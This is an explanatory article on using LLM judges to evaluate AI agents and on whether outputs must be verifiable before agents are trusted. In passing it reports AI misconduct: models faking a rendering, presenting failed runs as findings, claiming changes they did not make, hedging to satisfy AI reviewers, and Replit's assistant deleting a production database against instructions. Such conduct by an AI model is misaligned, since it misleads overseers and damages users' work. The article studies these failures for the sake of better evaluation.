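Even in the better example, using the judge didn't reduce the amount of labeling needed. If people had labeled 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been almost the same, at 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than the labels alone. If half the answers are right and the judge is equally good at recognizing right and wrong ones, it has to classify more than about 85% of each correctly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two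 answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

### Using rates measured on another agent

The labeled outputs and the outputs being judged can have different shares of right answers, because the formula uses only t and f. But t and f must be the same for both. Suppose a company's old and new agents are both right 60% of the time. The company measured t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on the old agent, but the new one makes more convincing mistakes, which raises f to 0.3. The judge accepts 62% of the old agent's answers and 66% of the new one's. Correcting both with the old rates gives 60% and 65.7%, so the correction increases the false improvement from 4 points to 5.7.

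*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that LLM judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable coding agents. The study compared judges' verdicts with test results for 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on the same agent software. Correcting a new agent version's results with the judges' error rates on an old version raised the error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the judges' apparent errors could be faults in the tests, and people have not yet reviewed the patches.

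AICET had more success with a regression that estimates each judge's error rates from five models' feedback and then predicts the quality of a sixth model's feedback. Its largest error was 1.2%. However, the tests covered only those six models, and all the feedback concerned the same programs. People spent about 200 hours labeling it.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends checking the calibration on a few labeled outputs from each new system. If the calibration no longer holds, the developer should recalibrate or make no claim about the success rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the first example, knowing only that f lies between 0.1 and 0.3 would put the success rate between 53% and 65%.

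### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's overall score without estimating t and f separately. The judge assesses all 10,000 answers, and people label a random sample of them, say 200. The developer then subtracts the people's score on the sample from the judge's score on the same sample, and lowers the judge's overall score by the difference. If the judge accepted 126 of the 200 answers and people found 122 right, the judge's score on the sample was 2 percentage points too high, so an overall score of 62% is corrected to 60%.

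With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the judge and the people disagree on about 14% of answers. The average difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 labels alone. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, which in this example makes 200 labels about as useful as 400 without the judge. The labeled sample has to be representative of the outputs being judged. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if the sample has a different share of right answers from those outputs, even when t and f stay the same.

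Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much labeling such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and the true ones. No unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels can make them worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. This is the usual situation when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge.

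The limit applies even to a judge whose verdicts are usually correct. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts will be correct 90.5% of the time and its average score will be exactly right. But its verdicts don't help identify which answers are right, and the developer needs as many labels to confirm that the average is accurate as they would need to measure accuracy without the judge.

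Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's stated probabilities raised the factor slightly, but not above two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. Larger savings are possible if checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, the limit is four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The models in these experiments are old, but the limit is mathematical, so it also applies to newer models.

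Li's later work suggests that a judge usually saves less when the goal is to compare two versions of an agent. Both versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, so only a few tasks distinguish them. Suppose the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, and r is the correlation between the versions' successes across tasks. If e is the corresponding correlation between the judge's errors, the extra value from the judge is multiplied by

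(1 − r) / (1 − e).

When r = 0.6 and e = 0.2, a judge that helps as much as doubling the number of labels when evaluating one version helps only as much as having 1.5 times as many when comparing two. In Li's data, adding a judge to 80 labeled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by 5%, about as much as labeling nine more tasks would.

### Ranking models without labels

A developer who only wants to know which of several models is best may not need labels. Since q = f + p(t − f), a model with a higher q also has a higher p if t is greater than f and both are the same for every model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that right-or-wrong verdicts are then enough to recover the ranking, though not the models' actual success rates. They can also allow for judges that favor themselves, given at least two judges and four models.

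The result doesn't extend to scales with three or more marks. Suppose a judge marks answers from 1 to 3 and gives these shares of each mark:

| | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 35% | 30% | 35% |

Both models average 2 on the judge's marks. If the judge's only fault is to give a 2 to 30% of the answers that deserve a 3, the true averages are 2.09 for A and 2.15 for B, so B is better. If its only fault is to give a 2 to 30% of the answers that deserve a 1, the true averages are 1.91 for A and 1.85 for B, so A is better. Marking more answers wouldn't help, because both explanations fit the same marks, so the developer has to know something about how the judge errs.

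Even with right-or-wrong verdicts, the assumptions can fail badly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. For example, a judge might answer yes-or-no questions itself, get 80% right, and accept any answer that matches its own. If model A gets the same 80% right and half of the rest, and model B gets everything right, the judge accepts 90% of A's answers, including the 10% where both are wrong, but only 80% of B's.

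*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, ranks models from pairwise verdicts and estimates each judge's reliability at the same time. It extends a standard model in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference in their quality. In a simple version, this chance is

1 / (1 + e^(−g(a − b))),

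where a and b are the models' qualities and g measures how well the judge distinguishes them. For a quality difference of 1, a judge with g = 2 prefers the better model 88% of the time and one with g = 0.2 only 55%. The method finds the qualities and values of g that best fit all the verdicts, and gives more weight to judges with a high g. On several benchmarks, its rankings agreed better with people's preferences than rankings that treated all judges equally.

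Instead of using labels, this method assumes that the judges all respond to the same quality. If most of them preferred confident answers regardless of accuracy, the method would rank models by confidence and give the least weight to a judge that ignored confidence. Collecting more verdicts would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

### Deciding on a single output

In the first example, the formula for accepted outputs gives an accepted answer an 87% chance of being right, and a rejected answer is 84% likely to be wrong. Correcting the average changes neither figure. To improve them, a developer needs more information about the particular output.

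Running a comparison in both orders removes verdicts that depend on the order, but doesn't catch cases where the judge prefers the worse answer both times. Repeating the same question removes random variation, but not a consistent bias such as a preference for the first answer. The random variation can be large. Norman and colleagues cite research in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, a setting that minimizes randomness, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

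Kwok, Li and colleagues combined a judge's repeated verdicts with finer scores and separate criteria. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, choosing among five attempts this way raised an agent's success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%. The judge still chose wrongly in 21% of comparisons between two attempts.

Combining judges from different model families can cancel out errors specific to one judge, but not errors they share. *GAUGE* (2026) used four judges to rank pairs of agents of nearly equal quality. The best judge got 27 of 87 pairs wrong, and averaging all four also produced 27 errors. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores differed by no more than the sampling noise lowered the error rate from 31% to 14.8% on the remaining pairs. The unranked pairs still have to be decided by another method.

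When judges are too lenient, a majority vote can miss most wrong outputs. If 14 judges each catch a quarter of the wrong outputs and err independently, a majority will reject only about 1% of them. Rejecting an output when at least four judges object will catch about 48%. AICET tried this rule for estimating models' success rates, and it cut the largest error from 14.8% with majority voting to 2.8%. For single outputs, the rule catches more mistakes than a majority vote but also rejects more correct answers.

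A developer can also refer an output to a person when two judges disagree. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are right, if each judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 and they err independently:

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 486 | 16 |
| Both judges reject | 6 | 256 |
| Referred to a person | 108 | 128 |

Of the 502 accepted outputs, 16 (3%) are wrong, compared with 13% for a single judge. A person has to read the 236 outputs on which the judges disagree. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, no output reaches a person, and 13% of the accepted outputs are wrong. People could detect these shared mistakes by also reading a random sample of accepted outputs.

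Referring cases to people can also distort an average. In the table, 60% of all outputs are right, compared with 64% of the outputs that the judges decided, because harder cases go to people more often. The developer has to include the people's verdicts when calculating the success rate.

### Loops that stop when a judge approves

Many agents revise their work until a judge approves it, so they report success on every task they finish, whatever the true success rate. *Below the Reliability Floor* (Agrahari and Joji, 2026) addresses how to recover the true rate from such loops. The correction formula can't do this from the final outputs alone. The judge accepted all of them, so q = 1, and with the example rates the formula gives an impossible success rate of 114%. If the loop saves its rejected drafts, a developer can apply the formula to all the drafts and then calculate how many accepted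 ones are right. That works only if t and f stay the same as the agent revises its work in response to the judge. A developer can avoid this assumption by labeling a random sample of the final outputs.

*Vibe Building* (2026) measured the effect of an unreliable judge on an agent that designs building structures. When an LLM judge decided whether a design met the requirements, the agent reported success on 49% of runs but succeeded on only 21%. A stronger judge outside the agent's loop did no better, with 57% of its acceptances wrong. When the decision was based on a simulator's results instead, reported and actual success were both 78%. The LLM judge was given the design and the building rules but not the simulator's results, so missing information explains part of the gap.

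A loop also gives wrong outputs repeated chances to pass. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that if each check of a wrong draft has at least a 5% chance of giving a misleading pass, the chance of at least one such pass in 20 checks is at least 63%. They correct for this by comparing each draft's score with those of stored failures that the judge scored highly. If 5% of those failures scored at least as high as the new draft, the draft gets a value v of about 0.05. The system converts each v into evidence and multiplies the evidence over successive drafts. With one standard conversion, 1/(2√v), a value of 0.05 multiplies the running product by 2.2, and a value of 1 halves it. To keep false releases to 5%, the system releases a draft only when the product reaches 20, which takes four values of 0.05 in a row.

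The 5% limit applies to tasks that the agent and judge can't reliably solve, however long the loop runs. It also holds only if new failures don't tend to score higher than the stored ones, so a new agent that makes more convincing mistakes would need a new collection. On tasks the agent could eventually solve, the system may still release a wrong draft too early. In a trial on short Python programs, Cho and Sun's method released fewer wrong drafts early than ordinary stopping rules did.

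No stopping rule helps much if the judge can hardly tell success from failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish agents that had completed a customer-service task from those that only said they had. Even with the full task specification, no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On another benchmark, some agents reported making a change when they had only read data. Reminding GPT-4o that reading data doesn't change it raised its score from 0.394 to only 0.537. A short program could instead search the log for a request that changes data.

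A judge can work well in a loop when it has definite conditions to check. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) used a judge to check mathematical conditions, including a limit on numerical error. With the judge, success on 72 new tasks from outside scientists rose from 53% to 89%.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) shows that when a program can check only some of the requirements, adding a judge can't increase false acceptances if an output must pass both checks. Text that tricks the judge won't get a bad output past the program, though a judge that wrongly rejects outputs can keep the loop from finishing. If passing either check were enough, anyone who fooled the judge could bypass the program.

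## Must an output be verifiable before an agent is trusted with it?

A bank, a hospital or a laboratory often has to act on a single output that no program can check and that two experts might judge differently. According to the claim from the first section, people shouldn't trust an agent with such work. The argument for it is short:

1. Agents make errors that look right.
2. An agent's confidence doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong.
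3. An independent check does show this.
4. So people should wait for a check before they trust an output.

### Are the premises true?

Some errors look right. In a freelance design project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, and according to The Decoder, catching it required opening the 3D model and inspecting the geometry. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Other errors are obvious, as when Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graphic for Epoch and crammed in so much information that a designer would have rejected it at a glance.

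The premise about confidence is only partly true. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and had each agent rate its confidence after every task. They distinguish calibration, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate, from discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20 tasks it failed.

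Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but not on GAIA, which requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning and where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Faulty answer keys in τ-bench had also made agents look more overconfident than they were. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and the agents' measured calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

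An agent's confidence can serve as a weak verifier for some kinds of work. Suppose 80% of an agent's right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones come with confidence above some threshold. Accepting only those outputs doubles the odds of being right, so if the agent is right 80% of the time overall, about 89% of the accepted outputs will be right. But someone has to set the threshold using outputs that people have already checked.

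Independent checks vary in how reliably they catch mistakes. A proof kernel almost never accepts a proof with an ordinary mistake, but between a third and two thirds of one model's wrong patches seem to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require the assumption that nobody should rely on an output if they can't tell whether it is wrong. Most objections are to that assumption.

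### The case for waiting

The strong position allows people to use an unreliable agent as long as something else decides whether to accept its output. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed such an arrangement for planning problems, called LLM-Modulo. A language model suggests a plan, and separate programs called critics check, for example, whether each action is possible when its turn comes. If a critic finds a fault, the model gets a description of it and tries again. If the critics are sound, a poor model can waste time but can't get a faulty plan accepted, so the user doesn't need to trust the model.

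*Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* makes a similar case for safety-critical systems. In its main example, GPT-4o wrote a formal model of a car's lock and key. The rule for leaving the key in the car required the owner to be nearby with the key but didn't require the door to be open. A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, found a sequence of actions that locked the key inside. GPT-4o then added the missing condition and limited who could lock the door, and the new version passed the check.

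The model checker could find this fault because its list of properties included one about the key. It would have passed a design that let a stranger unlock the door if no listed property ruled that out. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) leaves people to check that the question is the one they meant to ask, while the machine checks the answer. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person then reads a one-line statement instead of an enormous proof. Miranda accepts that this person must understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

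This division of labor works well when the question is short and the answer follows from it by logic. Miranda would extend it much further, and sees no reason in principle why even love couldn't be expressed formally. But even if a doctor could state exactly what would count as a good outcome for a patient, a proof that a drug will produce that outcome would need premises about how the patient's body will respond, and a kernel can't check those. *Trustworthy AI Agents* acknowledges that people can't fully formalize every part of a system, particularly in unpredictable surroundings.

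### Why do people trust doctors and lawyers?

Patients usually can't verify a diagnosis, and clients can't verify a lawyer's advice. They rely instead on the expert's track record and liability for negligence and, when possible, on being able to reverse a bad decision. If this is reasonable with doctors and lawyers, it isn't obvious why an agent should have to meet a stricter standard.

A defender of the strong position can reply that a track record consists of earlier checks, since someone found out whether previous patients recovered or previous clients won. Even a clean record doesn't rule out a significant rate of serious errors. If an agent has completed n tasks without a serious error, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious errors is about 3/n, so after 300 clean tasks the true rate could still be 1%. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic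 error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate from the record alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

An agent's record may also be a poor guide to its next attempt at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If a share s of the runs succeeds, the task scores

(2s − 1)²,

and the average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. Consider two agents that are both 80% accurate. One always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task 80% of the time and has a consistency of 0.36. A user who has checked the first agent's work on a recurring task knows what to expect next time, but a user of the second doesn't. Consistency was low for all 15 models. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, although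 most could cope with real technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Meeting these minimums is a better reason to trust an agent than accuracy alone, and it lets organizations trust outputs similar to those checked in the trial without checking each one. But someone still has to decide whether the agent succeeded on each trial task, so the method can't justify trust in a kind of work that nobody knows how to score.

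Liability gives a company a reason to check its agents and can get people compensated for mistakes. A tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, according to a 2024 American Bar Association article cited by Rabanser and colleagues. But liability doesn't help a customer recognize bad advice, and compensation can't make up for every injury.

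A stronger objection to requiring verifiable outputs is that some actions can be reversed, so people can act first and check later. This works only if someone notices an error in time to undo it. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Whether anyone can reverse such a deletion depends on the backups. They conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may still be useful to a person who approves each action, but shouldn't work alone.

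### When checking costs more than the error

Some errors are too cheap to be worth preventing. Suppose a wrong output costs L, and a check costs c and never rejects a right output. As before, p is the share of outputs that are right and f the share of wrong ones that the check accepts. The check pays for itself only if

(1 − p)(1 − f)L > c.

With p = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the left side is 4.5% of L, so checking an output is worth up to 45 cents if an error would cost $10, and up to $4,500 if it would cost $100,000. A check that also rejects some correct outputs is worth less.

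Checking outputs is a burden in practice. Rabanser and colleagues report that in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying what it produces. Mathematics has the strictest standard of verification, which Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts is impractical almost everywhere else. Mathematicians can doubt a claim until they are completely convinced because they study abstract objects, whereas knowledge of the world depends on fallible senses.

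Epoch AI, a research group, now partly automates basic chart-making, a low-stakes task where a bad chart is easy to spot and redo. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

Defenders of the strong position can allow such exceptions without conceding much. The calculation requires estimating p, by checking a sample of outputs, and L, which people can badly underestimate. The flawed pilot experiment would have done little harm if someone had rerun it, but much more if Epoch had published the false finding. Allowing exceptions does change the rule, however. It no longer requires checking each output, only checking enough to know that the harm from the remaining errors is acceptable.

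### Does requiring checks distort the work?

If an organization uses agents only for work it can check, it may start to prefer that kind of work. A hospital that wants better care could end up asking agents to shorten waiting times, because it can measure those every day.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw agents adapt to a check in a similar way. They gave agents two open research questions and had them send draft papers to AI reviewers. When the reviewers criticized the basic research design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing better experiments. This made the claims easier to defend, but one of the experts who graded the papers found so much hedging that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

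This is weak evidence against requiring checks, because the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. A more lenient outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

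A defender can also argue that the rule only limits what people delegate, so they can still value uncheckable work and do it themselves. This is true of one careful manager but less convincing for a whole field, because agents make checkable work much cheaper. If a funder can buy fifty measured improvements for the price of one study of an unclear question, the study may never happen, even though nobody decided it was unimportant.

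### People approve wrong outputs too

When no program can check an output, a person usually judges it instead, and people's approval can be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, each rejects about 12 of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line of a paper.

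Agents probably make this worse by producing more text than anyone can read carefully. A colleague of Miranda's had noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why or catch the errors in it. Miranda replies that people should read less but more carefully, concentrating on the statement and leaving the long argument to a proof checker. This is a good answer where a proof checker can check the argument, but a person would still have to check all of a loan memo or a research plan.

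Anyone who holds the strong position has to decide whether a person's approval counts as verification. It is sensible to count human review only where there is evidence that the reviewers catch enough of the serious errors. Counting every approval would forbid almost nothing, because someone can sign off on any memo, while counting none would forbid most professional advice, including advice from people. A bank could get some of this evidence by slipping memos with known mistakes into its officers' work. That would show how often they miss a wrong figure, but not how often they misjudge a risk.

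### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

Someone might trust an agent with uncheckable work because it does well on work that people can check. Kirgis and colleagues tested this inference. They took the questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and gave each agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

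The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The only technical fault they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed, which its grader called a kind of "proof by example".

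Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. But one experiment had similar failings when repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, so the result probably wasn't limited to one model. Even people who study agents had trouble predicting which parts would go wrong. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors.

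Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models against the requirements it sets for its own employees. In the October round, the best models met 65% of the requirements, and they did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The standard is strict, since a model can be useful without meeting every requirement, but someone then has to find and fix its mistakes. Models also did poorly at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE* and at inventing a training method in the study by Owen and Bye.

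Progress on checkable tasks may still be relevant to other work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, where human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8, though better supporting software accounts for some of the rise since the first tests.

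A higher benchmark score is therefore some reason to expect an agent to do other kinds of work better, but a poor guide to whether that work will be good enough. Training may explain part of the gap, because developers can automatically reward a model for passing a test but not for choosing a worthwhile question. To find out whether an agent can do work that can't be checked automatically, an organization has to have people who know the job grade a sample of it, as Epoch did.
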